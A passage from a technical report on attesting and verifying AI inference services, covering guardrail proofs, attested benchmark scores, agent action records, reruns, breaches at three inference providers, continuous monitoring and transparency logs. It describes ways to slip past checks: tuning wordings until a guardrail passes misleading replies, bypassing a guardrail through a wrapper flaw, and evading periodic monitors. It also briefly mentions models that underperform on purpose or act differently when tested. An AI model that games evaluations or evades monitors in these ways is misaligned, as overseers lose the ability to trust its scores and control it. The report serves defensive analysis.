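| Llama Guard 3 check | 547 ms | 421 ms | 30% |
| Reply to a prompt from a toxicity dataset | 2,828 ms | 2,050 ms | 38% |
| Loki fact check | 20,408 ms | 15,964 ms | 28% |
| Reply to a factual question | 2,408 ms | 1,930 ms | 25% |

The times varied widely, with a standard deviation of 1,663 milliseconds for the slower toxicity replies, so the percentages are rough. Producing a quote took another 98 milliseconds, and checking one took 5 milliseconds.

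The machine cost $0.192 an hour, 18.5 times the $0.0104 for a small ordinary machine that can run OpenClaw. It cost more mainly because a Nitro enclave keeps its whole system in memory and so needs a larger machine. The difference is about $130 a month, which might deter a hobbyist but would hardly matter to the bank.

Jin and colleagues warn against advertising the result as "proof of safety". The guardrails make many mistakes. On unsafe content, Llama Guard 3 had a precision of 0.59 and a recall of 0.54, so 41 per cent of its alarms were false and it missed 46 per cent of the unsafe text. Its F1 score, which combines the two, was 0.56. An unsafe reply it wrongly passed would come with the same valid proof as a harmless one.

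Because the guardrail is open, a malicious developer can also download it and privately test different wordings until a misleading reply gets through. Jin and colleagues give the example of a financial news agent that gives false advice along with a valid proof. The agent might even bypass the guardrail completely if a flaw in the wrapper let it run commands inside the enclave. Jin and colleagues suggest accepting only agents that consist of text instructions and contain no executable code.

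The quote also covers only the code that sent a reply out for checking and acted on the verdict, not the model that reached the verdict, because the experiments called Llama Guard 3 through OpenRouter. They reached every other model through outside services too. If the provider substituted a weaker classifier, or a program that called everything safe, the measurement would stay the same and every proof would still verify. The wrapper can check the service's certificate to confirm that it has reached OpenRouter, but the certificate does not show which model answered. To cover the classifier, the developer would have to run it in an attested machine as well.

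The chat version has a smaller weakness, because its quotes leave out the user's message. In the published example, a user asks whether to invest $20,000 in a new cryptocurrency. The agent's long reply mentions the sum and advises against investing, which makes the question fairly clear. A valid quote for "Yes, that is safe" would show that the agent produced those words after the guardrail ran, but not what question it was answering.

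### Tying a test score to a model

A developer that publishes a good safety score may have tested a different model from the one it serves. Imamura's property-based attestation can certify a score together with a weights digest. The earlier *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes in detail how to link the score to each reply. The developer wants to keep its weights secret, and the auditor wants to keep the test questions secret so that the developer cannot train the model on them. Both therefore encrypt their material and send it to a TEE that has sent them a quote covering its software and public key.

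The design has three stages, each in a new TEE:

1. **Preparation.** The TEE receives the full model *M*, makes a quantised copy *M*_q and produces a quote covering the digests of both. This stage is optional.
2. **Audit.** The TEE receives *M*_q from the developer and the test code and questions from the auditor. It runs the test in a sandbox, which prevents the code from interfering with the rest of the TEE, and publishes a single score *R* with a quote.
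3. **Use.** The TEE that serves customers downloads the two earlier quotes and includes them in its own start-up quote. It then loads the model and shuts down if the digest is wrong. With each reply, it sends a fresh quote covering the model's digest, the prompt, the reply and *R*.

A public transparency log preserves the quotes from the first two stages. With invented digests, a customer could trace a reply back to the test like this:

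```
Reply quote:        model 08fa…, prompt, reply, score 51.4
Preparation quote:  model 08fa…            ->  quantised copy c77d…
Audit quote:        copy c77d…, test 19e0… ->  score 51.4
```

According to the text, the audit quote binds the score to the model and the test, but the corresponding line of the published pseudocode passes only the digests of the model and the test to the hardware. If a programmer followed that line exactly, the quote would remain valid whatever score someone published with it. Adding the score to the report data would fix this.

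Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype on AWS Nitro with a quantised version of Llama 3.1 that has 8 billion parameters. They ran 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks, which covered multiple-choice knowledge questions, summaries and toxic replies. For comparison, they ran the same quantised model on an ordinary CPU and the unquantised model on an Nvidia GPU:

| | Nitro enclave | Ordinary CPU | GPU |
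|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 202 |
| Cost per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $0.12 |
| Correct answers | 51.4% | 52.6% | 58.9% |
| Toxic replies | 2.4% | 2.0% | 2.6% |

The paper's summary says the enclave prototype takes 2.2 times as long as a CPU and 21.7 times as long as a GPU. But in the paper's own figures, the ordinary CPU takes 21.7 times as long as the GPU, and the enclave takes about 48 times as long. A 300-token reply from the enclave would take nearly three minutes.

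Most of this overhead comes from running the model on a CPU, because a Nitro enclave cannot use a GPU. Schnabl and colleagues expect an overhead of around five times on GPUs with a confidential mode. It may be lower, since Schambach and colleagues measured throughput losses on such a GPU that correspond to an overhead of about 1.5 to 2.7 times.

The preparation quote shows that measured code made the quantised copy from the full model, but not that the two behave alike. The full model answered 7.5 percentage points more questions correctly than the copy in the enclave, partly because the two runs also used different context sizes. Schnabl and colleagues regard the copy's audit as a valid approximation for the full model, but if the bank's customers talk to the full model, it would be safer for the auditor to test that model.

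### From one test to other inputs

Even a perfectly attested score is based on a limited number of prompts. The toxicity rate of 2.4 per cent measured in the enclave means 12 toxic replies out of 500. If the prompts were a random sample, the model's true rate on such prompts could plausibly be anywhere from 1.4 to 4.1 per cent.

A perfect score would also leave some doubt. If a model fails with probability *p* on each prompt, it passes 500 independent prompts with probability (1 − *p*)^500. That probability is still 5 per cent when *p* is 0.006. A model with no failures in 500 prompts might therefore fail up to 600 times in 100,000 conversations.

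These calculations assume that customers send the same kinds of prompts as the test contains. The toxicity benchmark consists of messages that people sent to a general chatbot, while the bank's customers ask about refunds. Some customers will rephrase a request until they get the answer they want, so their messages are not a random sample. A pass supports a statistical claim about similar inputs, but it is much weaker evidence about unusual or hostile ones. It is almost no evidence about whether a customer can get the assistant to agree to a refund of 5,000.

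The model may also run under different conditions in use than in the audit. Schnabl and colleagues' audit quote covers the model and the test, but the supplier might later add its own instructions, connect the model to the payment system or change the sampling settings. The bank could ask for an audit of the complete assistant, with the same instructions and tools and with refund requests as prompts. Even then, the model might behave differently when it recognises a test. Schnabl and colleagues mention models that deliberately underperform in evaluations, and keeping the questions secret does not rule this out.

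Signed evidence is better suited to proving that a model has failed than that it never fails, because no number of good replies rules out a bad one. The quote for each reply includes the audit score, so a customer who received a harmful reply could show the reply and its quote to a regulator as evidence that the audited model had produced it. That one reply would disprove a claim that the model never behaves this way.

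### An agent's action and a TPM quote

For an AI agent, the important output is often an action. *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* (Sokolov, 2026) starts from a signed record of what an agent did, who authorised it and what the outcome was. In the bank's case, the record might show that the assistant paid a refund of 480 and that a supervisor approved it. Because the agent's own software writes this record, Sokolov adds a quote from a TPM, the component that holds measurement registers.

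The TPM signs its register values along with a small field that serves the same purpose as report data. Sokolov fills this field using the digest of the action's outcome and a fresh nonce from the verifier. One register is meant to contain a measurement of the model, so the signature would tie the outcome to a machine that had loaded that model.

Sokolov tried this on a single workstation with a software program that imitates a TPM. The boot process was simulated. The value in the model's register was an invented digest, because Sokolov did not hash an actual model, and the action record was also made up. A simple script acted as the verifier and gave these results:

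| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Expected register values and a fresh nonce | "Attested" |
| Another digest added to the model's register | "Contested": the signature is valid but the registers differ |
| An old quote sent in reply to a new nonce | "Expired" |
| A forged outcome presented with a genuine quote | Rejected |

The second result is the most useful to an investigator. The action record could show a properly approved refund while the registers showed that the supplier had swapped the model.

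The experiment confirms that the steps work together, and Sokolov claims only that. An imitation TPM keeps its signing key in ordinary software, so whoever controls the workstation can sign any register values. With a real TPM, the result would still depend on start-up software that hashes the model before loading it, and Sokolov notes that not every deployment has such software. A TPM also doesn't isolate the program's memory, so an intruder who took over the operating system after start-up could alter the running agent without changing the registers that recorded the boot.

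### Checking an answer by running the model again

None of these signatures requires the model to give the same answer twice. Sokolov's attestation quote ties an outcome to a machine whether or not the model's words were sampled at random. But a third party who wants to confirm the answer without relying on the supplier's code or hardware has to run the model again, and random sampling can produce a different answer.

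Suppose the refund model gives "approve" a probability of 0.60 and "refuse" a probability of 0.40. The software draws a random number *u* between 0 and 1 and chooses "approve" if *u* is below 0.60. An auditor who repeats the request with a new random number will get "refuse" 40 per cent of the time, even if the supplier is honest.

If the supplier discloses the seed, the starting value from which its software generates random numbers, the auditor can reproduce *u*. Rounding differences between machines may still change the probability slightly, say from 0.6000 to 0.6001. The choice then changes only if *u* falls between those values, which happens once in 10,000 draws. But a long answer requires many such choices, and one changed word can alter everything after it.

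Some designs try to eliminate these differences. *EigenAI* (2026) requires every honest rerun to produce identical bits when the model, chip architecture, prompt, seed and decoding settings are the same. Simply comparing the outputs can then settle a dispute. If even one bit could differ by accident, the comparison could not distinguish an honest supplier from a dishonest one.

*Tractable Asymmetric Verification for Large Language Models via Deterministic Replicability* (2025) also relies on exact repetition, but reduces the computation needed by checking only part of an answer. If an answer has five segments, the auditor can give the model the original prompt and the first two segments, then compare what it generates with the third. If the supplier had altered one segment, checking one at random would detect the change one time in five, and checking three would detect it three times in five.

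*DiFR* (2025) presents a test that tolerates small numerical differences. It compares the supplier's tokens with those that a trusted copy of the model predicts from the same seed. The two should differ only occasionally if the supplier is honest, but will differ more often if it secretly uses a heavily quantised model. Within 300 tokens, the test distinguished 4-bit quantisation from the proper model with an AUC above 0.999, meaning that it would rank a randomly chosen quantised answer as more suspicious than a randomly chosen proper one more than 99.9 per cent of the time.

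A dishonest supplier that may choose the seed can also generate a hundred answers with different seeds and send the one that suits it best, and a rerun with the disclosed seed will match. The bank can prevent this by choosing the seed itself or by requiring the software to derive it from the bank's nonce. Tsyrulnikov's receipt has no field for the seed or other sampling settings. A later version may add them, but the program would only be reporting its own settings. Tsyrulnikov warns that a verifier generally could not confirm them by rerunning the model, because inference on GPUs and similar chips does not repeat exactly.

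Rerunning also requires the model's weights and the customer's prompt, so for a closed model the bank would need an auditor with access to both. *TensorCommitments* (2026) describes checking every answer this way as prohibitively expensive, and says zero-knowledge proofs for large models take minutes per query.

A proof may also concern a different run from the one the customer paid for. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) proves that a fixed, quantised version of a model, which always picks the most probable token, gives a particular answer to a prompt. The supplier can generate such a proof by replaying the request afterwards. According to the paper, the proof is not evidence that an earlier run in ordinary floating-point arithmetic took place.

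## Valid attestations from services that were not secure

With the checks described so far, from start-up quotes to signed answers, the bank can confirm that a known program is running on sound hardware, but not that a service built on that program keeps customers' messages safe. In November 2026, break-ins or weaknesses became public at Phala, NEAR AI and Venice, three companies that sell attested inference. None of these cases required anyone to forge a quote or break a chip.

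### Phala's server in bypass mode

An experiment by the security company Dragos revealed the Phala case. Between July and November, its researchers sent about two million prompts to AI services. Each prompt contained a unique web link and a set of keys to an empty Amazon cloud account. These links and keys appeared nowhere else, so anyone who used one must have read the prompt that contained it.

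According to The Hacker News' *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* (2026), attackers had been stealing data from three inference providers, and none of the three knew until Dragos told them. The earliest theft dated back to mid-July. Some of the stolen requests carried a "zero data retention" flag, the setting under which a provider promises not to store prompts. In the largest breach, the attacker took every request Dragos sent during a few short windows in late October. These included requests the provider had rejected before a model ran, which suggests the attacker was copying traffic where it first arrived.

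On 22 November, the marketplace OpenRouter announced that it had removed three providers and withdrawn zero-retention status from 125 endpoints, some of them as a precaution. OpenRouter's *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026) links to an incident report from Phala but does not name the removed providers, and OpenRouter had still not named them on 1 December, according to *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026). Miller writes that they were apparently AtlasCloud, GMICloud and Phala. Linking the October details to any one of these companies would be a guess.

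Phala had advertised its service with the words "By construction, no logs." On its product page, Phala describes two encrypted connections, one from the customer to a gateway inside a TDX machine and one from the gateway to the protected machine that runs the model. For models Phala hosts itself, an attestation quote covers the key at the end of each connection. The customer's software can check the gateway's quote with a fresh nonce and compare its compose hash with a list of accepted releases.

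Miller reports that the breached server was running in a developer bypass mode. The attacker also had to break into Phala's monitoring dashboard, which had no TEE protection. Miller concludes that the TEE should have stopped the theft if Phala had used it properly. Kang (2026), summarising Phala's own disclosure in *Formally Verified ZDR AI Inference*, likewise writes that an attacker could read inference requests although the TEE hardware worked as designed. Steve Phillips, an open-source developer, had earlier reported similar problems, in which Phala's production traffic passed through software left in a bypass mode.

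Whether a customer could have noticed the bypass depends on what it switched off. A server outside a TEE cannot produce a valid quote for its connection key, so a client that required a quote from every machine that reads the prompt would not have sent the prompt. A client that checked only the gateway would have relied on the gateway to check the next machine. If the bypass disabled that second check, the only trace might have been a setting in the gateway's configuration, and the customer would have had to know that the setting mattered.

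Most of Phala's traffic came through OpenRouter, which sent about 40 to 75 billion tokens a day in the month before 11 November and none afterwards. Customers who sent an ordinary request this way connected to OpenRouter, not to Phala. They could not check Phala's end of the connection themselves and relied on OpenRouter to do so.

Phala's *Post-Mortem* (2026) describes how, on 1 June, an attacker used a bug outside the company's TEEs, in its cloud management interface, to change other customers' protected virtual machines. Phala fixed the bug and reversed the changes. Attestation could have exposed such a change only if it affected something that the hardware or the start-up software measured.

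### NEAR AI's missing password

NEAR AI serves models with SGLang, an open-source program that runs inside its TEEs. SGLang has control routes, addresses where an administrator can change a running server. One of them accepts new model weights and can run data it receives as code, so it should require an administrator's password. Miller found that NEAR AI's published configuration files never set one. The remaining barrier was NEAR AI's proxy, which decrypts and checks incoming requests. A flaw in the proxy let an outside request through, and an attacker used the flaw to run malicious code between 6 and 8 November.

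NEAR AI's *Security Incident Report* (2026), dated 9 November, confirms that the intruder could have watched requests, including those in confidential mode, on one inference server on 8 November. From that server, the intruder reached other systems and downloaded the account details of about 100 users of a discontinued chat product. The intruder also took the chat histories, settings and logs of 18 AI agents that ran outside any TEE. Logs exposed the access keys of two more customers. NEAR AI found no indication that anyone had opened stored chats or uploaded files.

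The company replaced its credentials, installed a fix on every inference server and reported the flaw to the SGLang project. Its report correctly states that confidential computing protects data from the operator and the host, but not from a vulnerability in the software inside the TEE. However, the report attributes the break-in to SGLang and does not mention the missing password or the flaw in the proxy, both of which were NEAR AI's responsibility.

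A quote from the affected server could have shown the right measurements throughout the attack, because the intruder took over the approved program while it was running and did not need to replace it on disk. NEAR AI's system builds on dstack, so a matching compose hash would have confirmed that the server was running the configuration with no password. That configuration was public, and a careful customer could have noticed the missing password by reading it, although finding the proxy's flaw would have taken much more work.

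After the fix, verifiers also have to remove the old configuration's digest from their lists of reference values. A bank that kept the digest would still accept an unpatched server.

### Venice's answer key

Venice resells private inference that other companies run. Its server passes the customer's encrypted prompt to a TEE, which needs the customer's public key to encrypt the answer. Venice uses a message format that NEAR AI designed and Phala kept for older clients. This format puts that key in a plain header beside the encrypted prompt.

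On 25 November, a security researcher known as KTibow pointed out that because Venice's server rewrites the header on every request, a Venice employee or an intruder on that server could substitute another key and read the answers. KTibow warned that the weakness could expose the rest of the conversation too. The finding is not evidence that anyone had read customers' answers.

The attestation could be valid in every respect. It covered the machine that received the prompt, and that machine encrypted the answer as its program instructed. The program could not check whose key it was using. A customer could not have learned of the rewriting from a quote, but Miller traces it to Venice's public guide for developers. The usual remedy is to put the key for encrypting the answer inside the encrypted part of the request, where the reseller's server cannot alter it.

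### Three causes and their remedies

| | Phala | NEAR AI | Venice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dates in 2026 | Disclosure in November | Attack on 6 to 8 November, report on 9 November | KTibow's thread on 25 November |
| What attestation covered | Machines that used the TEE | Serving software and configuration at start-up | The machine that answers prompts |
| Main cause | A server bypassed the TEE's protection | The measured software had flaws | A server outside the measured boundary controlled the answer key |
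| Where a careful verifier could look | A quote for every machine that reads prompts | The configuration and the proxy's code | The message format |

The bank's appraisal policy can deal with the first cause by rejecting any machine without its own valid quote. Stricter quote checks would not have helped with NEAR AI, where somebody had to find and repair faults in the code. Venice's customers needed a different message format because the reseller's server was outside the TEE by design.

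The causes also overlapped. Phala's attacker needed both the unprotected dashboard and the bypass, and the NEAR AI attacker moved from a protected server to unprotected systems. Venice's weakness was partly in the measured program, which accepted a key it could not authenticate.

Kang reports an audit of six TEE-based inference systems that found nine recurring classes of failure. In some cases, verification could pass with the wrong model or with unchecked generation settings. In others, there was no evidence that the CPU and GPU had taken part in the same computation.

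These cases don't establish that attested services are less secure than others. Apparently one of the three providers that OpenRouter removed relied on TEEs, although such providers carry very little of its traffic. But three removals are too few for a comparison. Attested services also tend to publish more of their code, which makes their faults easier for outsiders to find. Providers that offered only a contractual promise also failed in the same month. Kang cites the software company Notion's disclosure that its supplier Fireworks AI had retained data despite a zero-retention agreement.

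### What volunteer reviewers found and missed

Volunteers do most of the outside review of these services. According to Miller, the only professional audit of the software behind NEAR AI, Phala and Venice was zkSecurity's 2025 audit of dstack. Miller also knows of no private-inference provider with a bug bounty that covers it. A volunteer usually starts with the quote and the public source code and looks for a way the host could change what runs, or what the program can access, without changing the attestation.

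The company teemoon, which makes an Android app for NEAR AI's service, came closest to finding the problem. It had reviewed every NEAR AI image since July, dozens in all. In August its reviewers noted that SGLang's control routes required no password, and in September they added that only NEAR AI's proxy separated those routes from outside requests. But by teemoon's own account, its audits "missed both steps of the chain": the reviewers did not realise that one of the routes could run code, and they did not notice the proxy's flaw.

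Each observation could have looked minor by itself. A control route without a password is tolerable if no outsider can reach it, and a flaw in a proxy is less serious if the routes behind it can do little harm. The reviewers had to combine three facts about two programs, one of which NEAR AI had not written. The warning they published should have been reason enough to set a password, which would have blocked the attack even if nobody had found the other two faults. But the route still had no password in November.

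At Venice, four volunteer reviews of the affected code since March had missed the weakness KTibow reported. One was Miller's own, and two were by Juraj Bednar, who founded a hackerspace in Slovakia. Reviews of the same code are rarely independent. People who share a method and assumptions are likely to overlook the same things, so the fourth review may add much less assurance than the first. If the reviews had been independent, each with a 50 per cent chance of finding the fault, all four would have missed it only one time in 16.

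Professional audits find more vulnerabilities, or at least find them earlier. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) describes an audit of Meta's system before its launch. The audit found several vulnerabilities that undermined the promised privacy, and Meta fixed them before customers relied on the service. It missed the relay weakness in Meta's connection protocol.

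Public source code protects the bank only if people read it competently and the operator acts on their findings. When a supplier advertises open code, the bank should ask who has reviewed this release, what they examined, and which of their findings are still unresolved.

### Repeating the checks after start-up

NEAR AI's intruder arrived after the software had started, when the launch measurement was already final. Spina and colleagues propose to cover this period with continuous attestation, in which the machine keeps collecting evidence for as long as it runs. Their May 2026 draft for MITRE divides the evidence into three layers:

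| Layer | Examples of evidence | Main time of collection | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platform | Hardware quote, firmware versions, debug status | Start-up | Pass or fail |
| Image | Container digests, signatures, list of programs loaded at start-up | Start-up and container changes | Pass or fail |
| Runtime | State of the operating system's kernel, new processes, network connections | Every 60 seconds by default | Pass, alert or fail |

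The runtime layer has two parts. In the kernel, monitoring software hashes tables that direct programs' requests to kernel functions, and compares the results with hashes from start-up. It also checks the loaded kernel modules against an approved list. Outside the kernel, it tracks which programs start, which external addresses they contact and which kernel functions they use. If the refund assistant's server opened a command shell, or connected to an address unrelated to the model or the payment system, the monitor could report it.

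If any layer the operator has enabled fails, trust is withdrawn, and the bank could then cut off the assistant's access to keys and the payment system. An alert is milder and leaves access in place while the operator investigates. This option is useful because a check every minute means 1,440 checks a day. If each check had a one-in-1,000 chance of a false alarm, and every false alarm cut off access, the service would lose access more than once a day on average.

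Checking every 60 seconds also leaves gaps. Suppose an intruder alters a kernel table for 20 seconds and then restores it. A check at a random moment in the minute has a one-in-three chance of falling in those 20 seconds, and an intruder who knows the schedule can avoid it. A running log of new processes avoids this problem because it records each event as it happens. But even prompt detection cannot recover messages that the intruder has already copied.

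Spina and colleagues acknowledge that several kinds of attack can go undetected. Linux has tracing features that can attach code to kernel functions without changing the tables or the list of modules. A monitor that does not list these attachments must report the omission with its results. An attacker who stays within the program's normal pattern of behaviour will not trigger an alarm. The basic checks also will not find data hidden inside permitted connections, for example in the domain names a program looks up.

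In the NEAR AI attack, a monitor might have caught a new process or a connection from the inference server to an unrelated internal system. But if the malicious code had stayed inside the SGLang process and sent prompts out through that process's usual connections, the monitor could have missed it at every check, once a minute for two days. The monitor would also have missed Venice's weakness, because the measured software was behaving as its developers intended.

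### How a compromised machine can report that it is healthy

Much of the runtime evidence comes from the machine being checked. To check a kernel table, a program usually gets access to the table's memory through the kernel. An intruder who controls the kernel can show the program an untouched copy of the table and keep using the altered one. The program then hashes the copy correctly and reports a match.

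A fresh hardware quote does not rule out an intrusion after launch, because it repeats the launch measurement, and an intruder has no reason to add their own code to the measurement registers.

In Spina and colleagues' design, the *appraiser*, which compares evidence with reference values, also runs inside the TEE or next to it. It runs there because a thorough check may examine gigabytes of kernel memory, and because the raw evidence reveals details of the running system. The bank therefore receives a signed verdict without the evidence behind it.

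The draft allows two arrangements that differ greatly in strength. The appraiser can run in a container beside the application, where both normally depend on the same kernel, or at a higher privilege level that SEV-SNP provides within a virtual machine. In the second arrangement, an intruder who took over the application's kernel would have no direct control over the appraiser, although the appraiser could still misinterpret the memory it inspects. A bank told only that its supplier used "continuous attestation" would not know which arrangement it was getting.

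A separate component, the *publisher*, signs the verdicts and sends them to the organisations that rely on them. Spina and colleagues call the danger that it signs false verdicts the "lying publisher problem". The publisher is responsible for preventing replay. The information it sends with its verdicts includes the reporting interval and an identifier for the current period. The bank can use these to detect an old or missing verdict, if it treats silence as a failure. They do not help if the publisher signs a new but false "pass".

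To guard against that, the bank could require the appraiser to sign each verdict with a key that the publisher cannot use. The bank could also send a nonce and check the hardware quote directly. The quote would confirm the platform and the software measured at launch, including the publisher if it was measured, but the bank would still depend on the appraiser to assess the state of the running system.

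### Proving what the serving software can do

Formal verification tries to rule out certain faults before they take effect, while monitoring looks for signs of them afterward. Verification involves proving mathematically that a program has a stated property in every execution the proof's model covers. Kang proposes it because manual audits can find bugs but can hardly cover every possible execution. The project, called Confine, has produced two systems.

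The first, Verity, is a service designed for verification that runs the language model Qwen3-0.6B. Its proof shows that a successful response depends only on the current request and the approved model, and that it returns through the requesting client's encrypted channel. Verity also verifies controls on how the service creates worker processes and reuses private memory.

The first part of that property addresses a fault that ordinary memory checks can miss. While a model writes an answer, it stores intermediate results in a cache. Suppose a server handles Alice's medical question, reuses the cache for Bob and reads an old entry by mistake. Every memory access may be valid, yet Alice's data influence Bob's answer. If *s* and *s′* are any two possible states of the leftover memory, the proof has to establish that a successful response *r* to request *x* from model *M* satisfies

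*r*(*x*, *M*, *s*) = *r*(*x*, *M*, *s′*)

so the remains of earlier requests make no difference. The property leaves a service free to return nothing, and it does not concern whether the model's answer is true or wise.

The second system, Bastion, proves a narrower property of an existing program, llama2.c, without modifying it. The compiled executable cannot create, change or delete files, and it can write only to one designated private pipe, a channel to another program. The proof holds for any weights in the supported layout of Llama-2-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters, so new weights in that layout need no new proof. Because the proof covers the compiled executable, it would also rule out a back door, added by a faulty compiler, that wrote prompts to disk.

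Bastion's proof covers data only as far as the pipe, and it does not establish that the program computes the right answer. If the program at the other end of the pipe saves everything it receives, the service retains customers' data even though the theorem is true. The bank would need separate evidence about that second program.

Both systems depend on attestation to connect the proof to a running machine. In Kang's design, the TEE must identify the approved software and tie its communication key to that software, and the client must check this evidence before sending private data. The hardware must therefore be sound, and the mathematical model must accurately describe the processor and operating system wherever the proof relies on them.

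The proofs also cover much simpler software than most commercial services use. SGLang supports many models and has administrative functions, including the one NEAR AI's attacker reached. A proof that SGLang could send data only to the proper client would have to cover those functions, and every update to SGLang could require more work on the proof. Kang's results show that useful privacy properties can be proved for complete inference programs of modest size, but services like NEAR AI's still rely on testing and review.

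A proof also would not have helped Phala if the server that read the prompts had bypassed attestation. Verity's guarantee about the client's encrypted channel is the closest to what Venice lacked, but its value depends on how the specification identifies the client. If the specification defined the client as whoever holds the key sent in the header, Venice's message format could satisfy the theorem even while Venice's server read the answers.

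## Missing records and conflicting logs

A verifier can examine only the records it receives, so its checks can all pass even when records are missing or another party received different ones. Suppose the bank checks 1,000 signed records from the refund assistant and every one passes. The supplier could still have sent a 1,001st request to an ordinary server, where other software handled it and signed nothing. It could also have deleted the record of an embarrassing refund, or given an auditor a different set of records from the one it gave the bank.

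Transparency logs solve part of this problem. They are append-only lists, usually public, in which readers can detect changed or deleted entries and, with outside help, conflicting versions of the list. But they cannot include entries that nobody submitted.

### Inclusion and consistency proofs

*Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, by Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, describes public logs of website certificates, which let a site's owner notice a certificate that someone else obtained in the site's name. The log arranges its entries in a Merkle tree, like the one that lets a single quote cover many answers, and signs the root together with the number of entries.

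Take a log of the supplier's four software releases, with the toy hash function from the example of measurement registers. If the releases have the digests 12, 35, 58 and 81, the tree is:

```
First pair:   H(12‖35) = 1235 mod 97 = 71
Second pair:  H(58‖81) = 5881 mod 97 = 61
Root:         H(71‖61) = 7161 mod 97 = 80
```

An inclusion proof shows that the log contains a particular entry. For the third release, the log sends the bank 81 and 71. The bank hashes its own copy of the entry to get 58, computes 61 and then 80, and compares 80 with the signed root.

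A consistency proof shows that a newer version of the log only added to an older one. In this example, the bank saved the log's root when it had three releases, H(71‖58) = 77. The log now sends 71, 58 and 81. The bank recomputes the old root, 77, from 71 and 58, and the new root, 80, from all three digests, which shows that the first three entries are unchanged. If the operator had replaced the second release with one with digest 36, the first pair would give 72 and the new root would be 83. With a real hash function, nobody could feasibly construct a proof linking 77 to 83.

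Real logs also put a byte with value 0 before each entry and a byte with value 1 before each pair of digests before hashing. Otherwise, someone could present a pair of digests from inside the tree as an entry.

### Split views, rollback and witnesses

A consistency proof compares two roots that the same reader holds, so it does not protect readers who never compare their roots with each other. A dishonest operator could create a split view by showing the supplier's customers a tree that includes a release with a debugging tool and showing the auditor a tree that omits it. Both trees would be append-only, and every proof would verify.

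In a rollback, the operator presents an old version of the log as the current one. A bank that has already seen four entries will notice if the log now has three, but a new customer has no earlier copy to compare it with.

Laurie and colleagues acknowledge that a log can show different readers inconsistent views, and conclude that readers have to treat it as a trusted third party. Readers could exchange the roots they have seen, a technique called gossip, but the document does not define the method.

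Newer systems use witnesses, independent parties that store the last root they saw from each log. According to *tlog witness*, a public specification, the log sends each witness its new root with a consistency proof. The witness checks the proof against the root it stored and returns a timestamped signature. Under *tlog cosignature*, a companion specification, readers require signatures from a quorum of witnesses before they trust an inclusion proof. The timestamps also help against rollback, because a reader can reject a root that no witness has signed recently. The idea dates back at least to *Keeping Authorities “Honest or Bust” with Decentralized Witness Cosigning* (Syta, Tamas and colleagues, 2015), which proposed that a diverse group of witnesses should check and log every statement from a critical authority.

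A larger quorum makes it harder for the operator to get conflicting trees signed. If there are *n* witnesses and readers require *q* signatures, two conflicting trees need *q* signatures each, so at least 2*q* − *n* witnesses must sign both. With a quorum of four out of five, the operator needs three dishonest witnesses. With two out of five, it needs none, because it can show one tree to two witnesses and the other tree to two more.

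The customers and the auditor also need to rely on the same witnesses. According to a message on the mailing list of Sigsum, a project for logging signatures, if a client and a monitor trust entirely separate sets of witnesses, each set could receive a different tree from the log without anyone noticing. A witness checks only that the log is growing consistently, not that its entries are accurate.

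### Logs of releases and logs of events

Most transparency logs in AI services list software releases. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* describes a service that runs AI requests from iPhones and other devices on Apple's servers. Apple publishes the measurements of all code for these servers in an append-only log. A device sends its request only to servers whose attested measurements match a logged release, and encrypts it so that only those servers can read it. Apple therefore cannot secretly run one user's request on a special version of the software unless it can defeat the attestation.

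Apple promises to publish each software image within 90 days of logging it, or when the relevant software updates become available, whichever is sooner. Until then, researchers know that a release exists but may not know what it does. Publication later gives them evidence of any misconduct, and the prospect of this may be enough to deter it.

In 2026, Apple extended Private Cloud Compute to Google's data centres. *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* describes an append-only ledger, added for the extension, that lists all the Google hardware in the fleet. The ledger is location evidence, like the certificates in TEE Anchor. Apple planned to phase in the full protections over a summer preview.

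Rekor, Sigstore's public log, records signatures on software from many developers. If an intruder took over the supplier's build workflow and signed a malicious release, clients that insist on a log entry would reject the release unless the intruder logged it. Logging it would make it visible, but someone would have to be monitoring the log to notice. Trail of Bits' *Catching malicious package releases using a transparency log* (2025) describes work on a tool that notifies developers when a new signature appears under their identity. Sigstore's *Rekor v2* announced a redesigned log with built-in support for witnesses, which the software gained in November 2025.

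A log of releases shows the bank which programs an approved machine might be running, but not individual refunds, prompts or web searches. A log of events records these, so it is larger and far more sensitive. Even the number of entries can reveal something. In *CBOR Object Signing and Encryption (COSE) Receipts*, Steele, Birkholz and colleagues describe a log that holds only data breach notices, where proof that one notice is in the log also reveals how many came before it.

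### SCITT and its receipts

A supplier could put both kinds of entry into a log that follows SCITT (Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency and Trust), an architecture the IETF published in June 2026 as RFC 9943. *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains* (Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues, 2026) generalises the logging of website certificates to signed statements about any product. The *issuer* signs a statement, a *transparency service* runs the log, *relying parties* use the statements, and *auditors* check the log.

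To register its record, the supplier signs it as a COSE_Sign1 message that names the issuer and the subject. A DSSE envelope is not in this format, so the supplier would have to put the envelope, or a hash of it, inside a COSE_Sign1 message. The transparency service verifies the signature, checks the message against its registration policy, adds it to the log and returns a receipt. The registration policy must also be in the log, so that an auditor can later repeat the checks under the rules in force at the time.

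The receipt is a signed inclusion proof. For the third release in the toy log, it would contain the log's size (4), the entry's position (2, counting from zero), the digests 81 and 71, and a signature over the root, 80. The bank computes the root from its own copy of the entry and checks the signature against it. It can do this offline, years later, if it has the service's public key. A statement may have receipts from several services, which makes the bank less dependent on any one operator.

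The word "receipt" has two meanings here. Tsyrulnikov's inference receipt describes one response from a model, while a SCITT receipt proves that a log contains an entry. Tsyrulnikov suggests that a future version of the format could combine them by registering each inference receipt with a transparency service.

A SCITT service must register a statement before it releases the receipt. This improves on the older practice of certificate logs, which may sign a promise to add a certificate and add it later. Apple allows logs in its certificate programme up to 24 hours to do so, and Laurie and colleagues calculate that a wrongly issued certificate could be in use for twice the permitted delay before auditors can see it. According to Sachde, browsers do not check every promise they receive.

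The architecture also requires everyone with access to the log to see the same sequence of entries, but it leaves the method to each service. The bank should therefore ask whether a service relies on witnesses, on trusted hardware or only on its operator's reputation.

### Why a logged record may be late, false or one of a selection

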